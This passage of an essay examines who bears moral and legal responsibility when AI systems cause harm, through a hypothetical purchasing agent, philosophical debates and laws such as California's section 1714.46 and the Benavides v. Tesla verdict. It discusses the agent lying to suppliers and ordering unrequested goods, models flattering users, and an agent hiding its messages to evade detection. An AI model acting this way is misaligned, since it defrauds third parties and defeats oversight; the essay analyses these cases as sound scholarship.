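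The model also leaves out the choices that tracing depends on. The engineer who released the trading system and the director who bought it may both be outside the feedback loop, in which case they have no effect on outcomes in the model, although the system wouldn't exist without them. If *a* is below the threshold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that people will answer for the outcome. With one person, two machines and an *a* of 0.6, the person's share is at most 0.4 and the rest goes to the machines. Tibebu and Shemtaga count this as a legitimate division, but Matthias would call it a responsibility gap.

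They ran calculations on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but say that these test only their model's internal consistency. They also acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if a person can share responsibility for what the group as a whole caused. The theorem gives Matthias's argument little independent support, because anyone who rejects his first premise has good reason to reject the foreseeability bound too.

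### The purchasing agent, with and without warnings

Case 3 is a better test, because the agent can be equally unpredictable whether or not the people around it are careless. Suppose the firm's purchasing manager told the agent in January to get the lowest prices it could. The developer's instructions warned that the agent sometimes made false statements in pursuit of this goal, and described a setting that would require a person to approve every request for a special discount. In March a colleague told the manager that the agent had obtained an educational discount by claiming that the firm was a college. She replied that the savings were welcome, and left the agent as it was. In June the agent ordered twenty laptops that nobody had asked for, and got £4,000 off by claiming that the firm was a charity.

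Nobody at the firm made a choice in June, so we have to look at the manager's decision in March. She read the report, considered the savings and left the agent as it was, so she governed herself in making that decision. She could foresee that the agent would lie again to get a discount, even if she could not predict when or to whom. She could have prevented this by using the setting, which would have taken a few minutes a day. The supplier then lost £4,000 through the risk she had accepted.

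She is therefore to blame for the supplier's loss, much as she would be if she had kept employing a buyer after learning that he cheated suppliers. She might even be liable for deceit, since she wanted suppliers to believe the agent and did not care whether its statements were true.

She is less to blame for the money her own firm wasted on the unwanted laptops than for the money the supplier lost. Neither the instructions nor her colleague had warned her that the agent might order things nobody had requested. Its lies about discounts gave her some reason to doubt it in other respects, but not much reason to expect it to order twenty laptops.

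The developer can rely on Sparrow's point that people who use a system after a clear warning take on responsibility for the risk. This defence is good if the fault was hard to remove, but weaker if the developer could easily have removed it or switched the approval setting off by default to make the product look more efficient.

Suppose instead that nobody was careless. The developer tested the agent on 100,000 realistic purchases and found no false statements, and outside testers found none either. The manager instructed it to be honest, put a reasonable limit on its spending and had someone read its messages every Friday. The agent worked well for a year, but one Tuesday it ordered the laptops and claimed that the firm was a charity.

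Tracing still leads back to choices that people controlled, since the developer released the agent and the manager switched it on. Both knew that software can go wrong in ways that tests do not reveal. But such general knowledge is not enough for blame. If it were, careful drivers would be to blame for any accident they were involved in, because all drivers know that accidents happen. The developer and the manager took reasonable precautions against a risk that seemed small, so neither is to blame.

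Matthias is therefore right that nobody is to blame in this version, but not for the reason he gives. The agent's behaviour in June was just as hard to predict in the version with warnings, where the manager was to blame. Whether anyone is to blame depends on how well people acted before the harm.

On Friday, an employee finds the message about the charity and tells the manager. If the manager informs the supplier, repays the £4,000 and stops the agent until she knows what went wrong, the supplier has lost very little and has an explanation. But the supplier can blame her if she decides to keep the discount and say nothing, even if she was blameless on Tuesday.

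## Whether responsibility is found or assigned, and whether machines can bear it

If everyone took reasonable care and the purchasing agent in case 3 lied to the supplier anyway, no person deserves blame for the lie. This conclusion assumes that responsibility depends on facts about people, such as what they knew and how carefully they acted. Some philosophers and lawyers think that communities instead assign responsibility under their own rules, much as they decide who counts as married. If so, a community could change its rules and hold the agent responsible, whether or not it governs itself.

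### Hart's claim about "he did it"

Hart defended an early version of this idea in a 1949 essay, *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*. He argued that people use sentences like "he did it" mainly to ascribe responsibility, not to describe what happened. Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, reconstructs the argument from Hart's example, in which we see a blow and say that Smith hit a woman. If we then learn that she got in his way while he was hammering in a nail, or that she was about to attack him with a hammer, we withdraw or at least qualify what we said, although the blow was just as we saw it. Hart concluded that we had not simply been describing the blow.

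He treated action as a defeasible concept, an idea Willaschek later borrowed to explain guilt. His model was contract law, and he thought nobody could define such concepts by listing necessary and sufficient conditions.

In *Ascriptivism*, the philosopher Peter Geach (1960) attacked Hart's claim about language, arguing that it is usually absurdly solemn to treat a report of what someone did as a verdict on them. He also told a story about a man who fell out of a palm tree and broke a bystander's neck. When the dead man's brother demanded blood for blood, the chief told him to climb the tree and fall on the culprit. The brother declined. He may still have held the man responsible, but he clearly knew the difference between falling on someone deliberately and falling by accident.

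Geach's main objection was about sentences that begin with "if". Someone who says "If Ruth took the money, she owes the baker fifty pounds" isn't accusing Ruth of anything. But if we then learn that Ruth took the money, we can conclude that she owes fifty pounds. This reasoning works only if "Ruth took the money" means the same thing both times, so the meaning of that sentence cannot consist in the act of holding her responsible.

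Hart accepted the criticism. He left the essay out of *Punishment and Responsibility*, and in a 1988 interview he said its central claim was wrong, although parts of it were useful and true. Duarte d'Almeida thinks Geach's objection was a bad reason to disown the essay, because Hart's real argument depended on defeasibility and not on what people do when they say "he did it". Loui (1995) reports in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism* that even critics found defeasibility the most agreeable part of the essay.

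Geach was right about the language, but his objection does not show that responsibility is independent of human rules. Someone who says "If the striker was offside, the goal doesn't count" also accuses nobody, and "offside" means the same there as in the referee's decision. Yet no striker would be offside if people had not invented football. Ruth's responsibility could likewise be a fact that depends partly on rules people could have made differently.

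### Hage's case for holding machines liable

The legal theorist Jaap Hage argued in 2017 that people attribute agency and responsibility rather than discover them. In his view, science leaves no room for conscious experiences such as intentions or acts of will to move anyone's muscles. We attribute intentions and acts of will to ourselves because of how acting feels, and to other people by analogy. He concluded that we could also attribute agency to companies or software, and that the only question is whether this would be desirable.

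One objection is that people sometimes deserve blame because they could have acted differently, but software never deserves it. Hage answers with a dilemma. Suppose Claude causes a car accident because his children are quarrelling in the back seat. If we consider every fact about Claude and his situation, then either he could not have avoided the accident or, if determinism is false, whether he avoided it was a matter of chance. If we disregard the quarrel, we can say that a competent driver like Claude could have avoided the accident. But we chose which facts to disregard, so his ability to avoid it depends on our practice of holding people responsible and cannot justify that practice.

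Hage would therefore justify liability only by its good effects. Liability can influence the liable agent and others, and it can satisfy people who want wrongdoers to face consequences. A simple program would not respond to being held liable, although its liability might prompt its programmer to make it more careful. A more sophisticated program could take the risk of liability into account when deciding what to do. Hage sees no fundamental reason against holding such systems liable, but accepts that holding their programmers or users liable may work better.

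The dilemma is weaker than it looks. A driving examiner's rules determine which skills the test covers, but not whether a candidate can park. Similarly, we have reason to disregard the quarrel because most parents can ignore the noise or pull over. A community that also disregarded heart attacks would be mistaken about what drivers can do, not just following a different custom.

Hage's own theory also depends on capacities, because liability can only influence an agent that is able to take it into account. Good effects are not enough to justify blame. If a court could calm an angry town by punishing an innocent technician, the technician still wouldn't deserve the punishment. Even if people assign responsibility rather than find it, they need reasons for assigning it to one person and not another. For blame, those reasons must include what the person was able to understand and do.

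The law has more freedom when it assigns liability. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, examines a common argument against legal responsibility for AI:

1. Nothing can be legally responsible without certain characteristics, such as consciousness or free will.
2. AI systems lack those characteristics.
3. So AI systems cannot be legally responsible.

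Waltermann rejects premise 1 because people make the law and can attach legal responsibility to whatever they choose. This is correct, and until 1846 English law even confiscated carts and other objects that had killed someone. But the carts did not deserve to be confiscated, and a computer would not deserve punishment just because a statute imposed it.

### Companies as responsible agents

Companies are a better test than carts because people often blame companies. A company can own property, sign contracts and be guilty of crimes, although it doesn't have a human-like mind.

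*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company's safety standards were terrible, but no court held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. A manslaughter case against the company collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors could not prove the guilt of anyone who counted as its directing mind.

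List warns that this does not by itself show that the company was responsible. Perhaps it is just an unfortunate fact that some disasters involve less blame than we would like. He therefore asks what anything must be like to be responsible, building on *Group Agency*, his 2011 book with the philosopher Philip Pettit. An agent needs:

- states that represent how things are, like beliefs
- states that represent how it would like things to be, like desires
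- the capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those desires and in line with those beliefs.

These conditions are easy to meet. List says that we can interpret even a thermostat as meeting them, and nobody blames a thermostat for a cold room. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must also have:

- moral agency, the capacity to make judgements about what it should do and to be guided by them
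- the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it
- enough freedom and control to make the choice.

A company can meet these conditions if its procedures allow people to raise moral questions and ensure that the company acts on the answers. Its judgements may then differ from those of every person in it. Suppose the three directors of a ferry company have agreed to postpone a repair only if the fault is minor, an inspection is due soon and the crew knows about the fault. They vote on each point.

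| | Is the fault minor? | Is an inspection due soon? | Does the crew know? | Should the repair wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The board, by majority on each point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No director thinks the repair should wait, but the board's procedure commits the company to postponing it. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, cites mathematical results showing that such conflicts are a general problem for groups that try to reach consistent judgements. The directors may still be to blame, since each could have objected when they saw the result. List accepts that individuals are responsible for designing, authorising or carrying out what a group does, but denies that their responsibility must always add up to the group's.

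Some philosophers think groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense, a view that *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) presents alongside List's. On this view, a company can be liable for a disaster, but only human beings can deserve blame for it. Corporate liability cannot settle the dispute, because there are good practical reasons to make companies pay whether or not they really have intentions.

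### How far a machine meets the conditions

The purchasing agent in case 3 meets List and Pettit's conditions for agency. It tracks prices and stock, aims to buy cheaply and places orders accordingly. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that List and Pettit's standard example of an agent is a simple robot. If the purchasing agent could read the firm's records, it also had the information that the firm was not a charity.

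The agent may even have chosen freely. According to *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025), a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and acts as it does because of its beliefs and desires. It need not be unpredictable or exempt from the laws of nature. We should credit it with these features if doing so explains its behaviour well. We might explain the order by saying that the agent could have paid the normal price but wanted the discount. But a chess program can choose between moves in much the same way, so having this kind of free will does little to show that a machine can bear responsibility.

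The moral condition is the hardest to meet. A language model can explain why lying to suppliers is wrong, but this judgement must also guide what it does. If the agent made no false statements in 100,000 test purchases, something in it seems to respond to the difference between truth and falsehood. That is not enough to show that it understood why the difference matters to the supplier.

Companies are a poor guide to whether machines can bear responsibility, because companies can use their members' moral understanding. If a director objects that a pricing plan is unfair, the board can discuss the objection and drop the plan. List observes that human beings make up a company, whereas they normally only create an AI system and influence its behavior. He takes this to support the claim that the system's agency is its own. But it also means that a system acting alone must have its own moral understanding,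 because it has no human members to supply it.

*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that robots can never be responsible, because engineered things cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires. But in one of Pereboom's stories, neuroscientists program a man named Plum to reason selfishly, and compatibilists who still blame Plum cannot excuse a robot merely because somebody designed it. List compares designers to parents, who shape their children but do not normally answer for what those children do as adults. Designers can choose a system's goals far more precisely than parents can choose a child's, so the comparison weakens the objection to robot responsibility but does not fully answer it.

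### Whether optimising systems can respond to norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that today's language models cannot be governed by norms, however capable they become. The argument concerns models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers use their preferences to build a scoring system, then train the model to produce answers that score well. The argument runs roughly as follows:

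1. A system governed by norms must treat some limits as absolute, so that no benefit can justify crossing them.
2. It must be able to stop when it is about to cross such a limit, without first comparing the benefits of stopping and continuing.
3. A system that optimises turns all values into a single score and always pursues the highest one.
4. So it cannot meet either requirement, and more training won't change this.

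If accuracy is worth 100 points, a system that maximizes its score will sacrifice accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma thinks this explains why models flatter users and invent facts. Filters that block certain outputs do not help, because they control the system from outside. Training a model on written principles does not help either, since the principles become part of the score.

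Premise 1 is too strong as a condition for responsibility. Most moral reasons can be outweighed by others, as when someone breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to take an injured stranger to hospital. People also give up limits they should keep. We blame an official who refuses a bribe of £100 but accepts one of £1 million. Sarma can say that the official had the capacity to refuse and failed to use it. But a model that gives in under pressure might have that capacity too, so its failures do not prove that it lacks the capacity.

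Premise 3 seems to rest on a confusion between how a system came about and how it now works. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but people don't make every decision by estimating how many descendants they will have. Similarly, a trained model normally answers users without using the scoring system from its training. Training may have left it with a stable tendency to be honest, or with a tendency to lie whenever lying would have scored well. Researchers have to study the model to find out which.

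An optimising program can also obey some absolute limits. It could search for the lowest price it can get without making a statement it has classified as false, and no saving would then justify a lie. Sarma objects to ranking values in this way because the system must at some point stop pursuing the more important value and turn to the next. But that problem does not arise with a rule against false statements, because each statement either breaks the rule or does not. The difficulty is getting the program to recognise false statements reliably.

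Sarma therefore does not show that machines can never respond to norms. The argument is still a good warning against assuming that a model values honesty because it talks about honesty well. Nothing in case 3 shows that the purchasing agent understood what it owed the supplier, so there is little basis for blaming it.

### What legal personality could achieve

A court might have reason to treat a machine as a legal person even if the machine cannot deserve blame. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies grant for practical purposes. They think societies can divide the bundle, so that an AI system could, for example, sign contracts and face sanctions but not vote.

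Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim may have nobody to sue. They compare this to maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship to pay a claim when the ship's owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

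The comparison with ships supports giving courts power over a machine, but not necessarily making it a legal person. In 1998 the House of Lords held that a claim against a ship is really a claim against its owner, and English courts still seize ships. A court could likewise have the power to take money from a machine's account without treating the machine as a defendant.

Legal personality could still be useful if it gave the agent a fund from which victims could claim, but its usefulness would depend on how much the fund held. A firm might leave only £50 in its purchasing agent's account and then tell the supplier to sue the agent. Waltermann answers that the law can hold the firm and the agent responsible together, so that people cannot use the agent to avoid responsibility. This solves the problem, but the supplier then gains little from suing the agent, because the firm can pay the whole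 claim.

A court could also order the agent to stop contacting suppliers, or order its shutdown. But if the firm controls the agent, the court can give the order to the firm. If nobody owns the agent, the court may be able to give the order to the company that runs the servers. An order addressed to the software would achieve nothing unless the software could and would obey it. Legal personality is therefore most useful for systems without an owner, and may be unnecessary even for them.

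List proposes a different safeguard, under which regulators would allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody has agreed to take over liability for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult to meet and regulators have other ways to check a system's quality. The objection seems right for a diagnostic tool that doctors can test thoroughly, even if the tool doesn't understand why health matters.

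### Whether a machine could commit a crime

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued in 2010 that an AI system could meet the usual requirements for a crime, because it can know facts by receiving and processing information and can intend a result by pursuing it as a goal. On this reading, the purchasing agent knew that the firm was not a charity and, to get a discount, said that it was one. Hallevy thought courts could adapt existing punishments to machines, for example by deleting the software.

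Knowledge and intention are not enough for guilt. A nine-year-old can knowingly lie to get a discount, but English law treats children under ten as incapable of committing a crime. Hallevy's account may therefore show that the agent did what the definition of fraud describes without showing that the agent is capable of guilt.

In 2019, Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch took a more cautious view. They argued that punishing AI is not a conceptual mistake, since the law already attributes mental states to companies, and that it might deter developers or publicly condemn a wrong done to a victim. But they thought punishing AI would require large changes to the law, and that more modest changes to people's liability could achieve most of the benefits. This seems right as long as there are people whom the law can deter directly, because the fear of a fine gives a developer a reason to make a system safer,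 just as the fear of losing a valuable system does.

Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor proposed in 2024 that society should try to deter such systems without blaming them. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. If a system pursues profit and treats penalties as costs, it will avoid an offence whenever the expected penalty is greater than the gain. With a gain *g*, a probability of detection *p* and a penalty *s*, that means:

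*p* × *s* > *g*

If the purchasing agent could gain £4,000 by lying and had a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed £40,000 to deter it. The agent would not need moral understanding to be deterred, as long as it included penalties in its calculations. But it would also have a reason to make detection less likely. If it could hide its messages well enough to halve the chance of being caught, a penalty just above £40,000 would no longer deter it. Designers might do better to block the dishonest act than to penalize it.

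In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents that hire people for physical tasks through online platforms. An agent might go beyond its user's lawful instructions and pay a courier to collect a parcel of stolen goods. If the courier did not know about the theft, he would lack the guilty mind that most offences require. When a human organiser uses an innocent person in this way, the law can treat the organiser as the offender, but current law does not regard an AI agent as a person with a guilty mind. Krook considers holding the agent itself criminally responsible but finds this unsatisfying in practice.

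Punishing the agent would also be morally unsatisfying. A court could delete it, which would stop that copy from arranging more thefts and might comfort the victim. But calling the deletion a punishment would not make it deserved, and a guilty verdict could mislead the victim into thinking the agent understood what it had done wrong.

### Laws that refuse AI personality

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. In 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, using or interfering with them.

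Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI.

These laws prevent a firm from using a machine's legal personhood to limit what the firm has to pay, but they cannot determine what a machine is capable of. If a future automated purchasing agent really understood that lying wrongs a supplier and lied anyway, an Idaho court still could not treat it as a person. But the supplier might be justified in resenting it, since resentment in Strawson's sense does not depend on legal status.

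## Rules for dividing liability among people and automated systems

If the purchasing agent in case 3 cannot be a defendant, the supplier, the firm that used the agent or the developer that built it must bear the £4,000 loss from its lie. Some of the rules that legislators and scholars have suggested make people pay only if they used their own judgement badly, for instance by ignoring a warning. Others make a company pay because of its position, whatever anyone there knew or decided.

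### California's ban on blaming the machine

In 2022, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) recounts, Air Canada's chatbot told passenger Jake Moffatt to book a full-price ticket to a grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

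California's legislators discussed the case in 2025 when they considered the bill AB 316, which became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code and has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under this section, if someone sues over harm that an AI system allegedly caused them, defendants who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this argument.

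Defendants can still use any other defence. The section expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of any other person or entity. Business groups had worried that the original bill would exclude such evidence. Amendments in the Senate ended the opposition, according to the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter from one of the bill's sponsors to the governor.

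The exception for foreseeability matters because defendants who call a system autonomous often mean that nobody could have foreseen what it did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) discusses the bill before those amendments and quotes another committee's view that the bill would stop defendants from arguing that AI "acted unforeseeably". Under the final text, defendants can still make most of that argument.

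Suppose the supplier sued the firm in California. If the manager had ignored warnings about the agent's lies, the firm could not argue that the agent had lied on its own, but that would have been a poor defence anyway. If everyone had been careful, the firm could still argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the lie, and the supplier might lose, as it might have before the new law.

Section 1714.46 seems to prevent a jury from assigning part of the fault to the machine, because it lets defendants point only to the fault of another "person or entity", which presumably means people and organisations. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's model, machines could take 60% of the responsibility for an outcome. If a court divided damages that way, the supplier would lose 60% of its compensation, because the agent has no money to pay its share.

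The Children's Advocacy Institute compares Section 1714.46 to the rule that the negligent owner of a dangerous dog can't blame the dog. California's rule on dog bites is stricter. An owner is normally liable when a dog bites someone in a public place, even if the owner was careful and the dog had never bitten anyone before. Section 1714.46 creates no such liability for AI, so it doesn't make a careful user liable when an AI purchasing agent lies.

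The Assembly committee justified the bill by saying that AI systems "are not responsible actors" but tools. The section would apply even if AI systems were responsible actors. How much self-governance a defendant must have to be liable still depends on the type of claim, such as deceit or negligence.

### Defective software in the European Union

Since 1985, European law has made manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if they were not careless, but it was unclear whether the law covered software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

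A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after its release. The manufacturer of Matthias's robot dog therefore could not defeat an injured child's claim just by showing that the dog had learned to gallop on its own.

The child's parents would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if it does not comply. Courts must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a system is so complex that claimants still find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its connection with the harm, they need only show that the defect or connection is likely.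 The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption.

Manufacturers have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect while the product was under their control. The test is what anyone could have discovered, not what a particular company's engineers knew. The robot dog's manufacturer would find this defence hard to use, because people already know that learning machines may find dangerous ways to reach their goals. The directive also lets member states exclude the defence under certain conditions.

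So an injured person can win without showing that anybody at the manufacturer made a bad decision. But individuals can claim under the directive only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to their property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. They can't claim for purely financial losses, and companies can't claim at all. The benefits claimant in case 2 and the supplier in case 3 therefore couldn't use the directive to recover the money they lost.

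Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill to do this in December 2025. The new rules cover products that reach the market after the deadline, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones.

The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume that a company's breach of a duty of care caused its AI system's output, if the breach had probably influenced that output. The company could have tried to prove otherwise. The supplier could have used this rule against a manager who ignored warnings, but not against one who had been careful.

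In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law therefore still decides most claims about financial loss or discrimination. As a result, Europeans have better protection when a robot damages their property than when software wrongly refuses them a mortgage.

### Cars without a responsible driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after it made an illegal U-turn. They could not give anyone a ticket because there was no driver. Since 1 July 2026, a California law passed in 2024, AB 1777, has allowed police to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The company must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates such cars and can restrict or withdraw a company's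 permit.

An officer who writes a ticket normally assumes that somebody was driving and could have obeyed the rule. The notice doesn't require that assumption, because it goes to a company that may have had nobody watching the car. It is best understood as evidence about whether the company's cars are safe enough to stay on the road. One illegal U-turn may show very little, but fifty at the same junction would show that the company has a problem it ought to fix.

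Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat of a self-driving car is called the "user-in-charge". While an authorised system is driving, the user-in-charge cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from the way the car drives, such as running a red light. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car behaves. It must have enough money and competence for this, and regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation.

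The Act protects the user-in-charge even if they are able to watch the road and stop the car, because the point of a self-driving car is that its user does not have to supervise it. This protection also avoids making the user one of Elish's "moral crumple zones".

The car can issue a "transition demand", a signal to take control within a set period. The user loses this protection and becomes responsible for the driving once they take over or the period ends. They must therefore stay fit to drive, and drinking on the way home is still an offence. This part of the Act does assume that users govern themselves, but it also gives them a fair opportunity to do so, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets no minimum time for overseers to intervene.

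The transition period could still be too short for some people. Someone who has been reading for an hour may need longer to understand a complicated junction than to put their hands on the wheel. If regulators approve a period based on how fast alert test drivers react, ordinary users may become responsible before they can drive safely.

Injured people have a separate route to compensation under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If a self-driving car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else responsible. An injured cyclist, for example, does not have to find out which sensor failed before being compensated. The government expects the full system under the 2024 Act to be in place in the second half of 2027.

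### Software as an agent

Companies already pay when their employees wrong people at work, and some scholars want to extend this to software. In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner match different rules to different relationships between people and machines:

- **Digital assistance:** A program carries out a task for a person or firm, as in case 3. If it breaches a duty that would bind a human doing the same job, the person or firm pays, as an employer would.
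- **Hybrids:** A person and a program work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. The decision counts as the work of the combination, and the enterprise behind it pays.
- **Interconnected systems:** Many programs react to one another, and nobody can say which of them caused the harm. A fund financed by the industry compensates the victims.

Beckers and Teubner would give a digital assistant a limited legal status so that it could act on its user's behalf, but it would not own money or pay damages. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce found that nobody can be vicariously liable for a machine under English law, and Beckers and Teubner's rule would fill that gap. If a firm's assistant told a lie that cost a supplier £4,000, the supplier could recover the money from the firm even if everyone there had been careful, because a human buyer who told the same lie would have wronged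 the supplier.

All of these rules can make a person pay even if they did not choose badly. The argument for them is that whoever gains from delegating a task should bear its risks. This is easy to accept for a firm that saves money by replacing a purchasing employee with software. It is less clearly fair to a disabled person who needs an automated assistant to do their shopping, unless insurance against its mistakes is cheap.

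It may also be hard to tell an assistant from a hybrid. The benefits officer in case 2 could be using the software as an assistant, or the two could be making the decision together. Her employer would probably pay in either case. The classification would matter more if she were self-employed, since the rule for assistants might make her pay alone, while the rule for hybrids would place liability on the enterprise that organised the work.

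Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions, so these rules could leave harm without a remedy when a company uses a program instead of an employee. They would judge a program's conduct by objective standards, such as whether it was reasonable, or sometimes treat the program as if it had intended the conduct's foreseeable results. The people and companies that design or use the program would be responsible as its principals, much as someone who acts through a human agent is responsible now.

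Under American defamation law, a public official who sues must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or showed reckless disregard for the truth. This test is hard to apply when a chatbot invents a bribery charge against a senator. The developer may never have seen the statement, and in Ayres and Balkin's view the program has no state of mind to examine. They would instead ask whether the developer had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of such inventions.

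Courts already apply objective standards to people who cannot meet them, as the Court of Appeal did to Vince Randall despite his delusions. If Randall did not need self-governance to fall below the standard of a reasonable person, a program does not need it either. Choosing the standard is harder. A reasonable human buyer would not claim that the firm was a charity, but even the best purchasing program might do so once in 100,000 orders. The firm would have to pay for that false claim if courts compared the program with a human buyer, but might not if they compared it with other programs.

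The human standard seems better for tasks that people used to do, because otherwise a firm could reduce what it owes its customers by replacing its staff with programs. It works less well where programs are much more reliable than people. If a diagnostic tool misses a tumour that most doctors would also have missed but every rival tool would have found, the patient has good reason to prefer a comparison with the other tools.

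The proposals have quite different consequences for the supplier, even if its loss is the same:

| Rule | The manager ignored warnings | Everyone was careful |
|---|---|---|
| California's section 1714.46, with a negligence claim | The firm probably pays | The supplier probably bears the loss |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The supplier has no claim | The supplier has no claim |
| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | The firm probably pays, and causation is easier to prove | The supplier bears the loss |
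| Beckers and Teubner's rule for assistants | The firm pays | The firm pays |
| Ayres and Balkin, using the standard of a human buyer | The firm pays | The firm pays |

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The largest award so far against a maker of driver-assistance software divided responsibility between the company and a driver. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

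McGee settled separately, and the case against Tesla went to trial in Miami. The claimants said that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. They also said that Autopilot was defective because it could be used on roads it was not suited to, did too little to check that drivers were paying attention, and did not brake for obstacles outside the car's lane.

In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the accident.

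Tesla's best point is that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which instructed the car to keep going. This is a weaker answer to the claim that Autopilot should not have worked on that road at all. A driver who knows that nothing else is steering has a strong reason not to reach for a phone. But no one can be sure that McGee would have kept his eyes on the road without Autopilot, since drivers without it look for dropped phones too.

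Tesla's advertising may also have affected how drivers behaved. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". The footage had been staged. Britain's 2024 Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself.

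In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Jurors evidently thought McGee's carelessness did not break the chain of causation. That conclusion is easier to defend than it would be for most products, because one alleged defect was a failure to stop drivers from being careless. The police in *Reeves* lost for a similar reason.

The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, reports that $59 million of this was for Benavides Leon's parents, which left $70 million for Angulo. Florida has abolished joint liability in most such cases, so each party at fault owes only its own share. Tesla therefore owed:

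0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The total was $242.57 million. Tesla could have settled for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

These two sums rest on different assumptions about Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla's appeal, points out that the claimants relied only on strict liability, so they did not need to show that the company was at fault. Punitive damages in Florida require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. To award them, the jury therefore had to find that Tesla had made seriously wrongful choices, not just sold a defective car.

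Courts have disagreed about whether Tesla's choices were bad enough to justify punitive damages. Earlier in 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow them over another fatal Autopilot crash, partly because Tesla had warned drivers to stay attentive. But in February 2026, the trial judge in *Benavides*, Beth Bloom, found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief against the verdict in July, and its page about the brief, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

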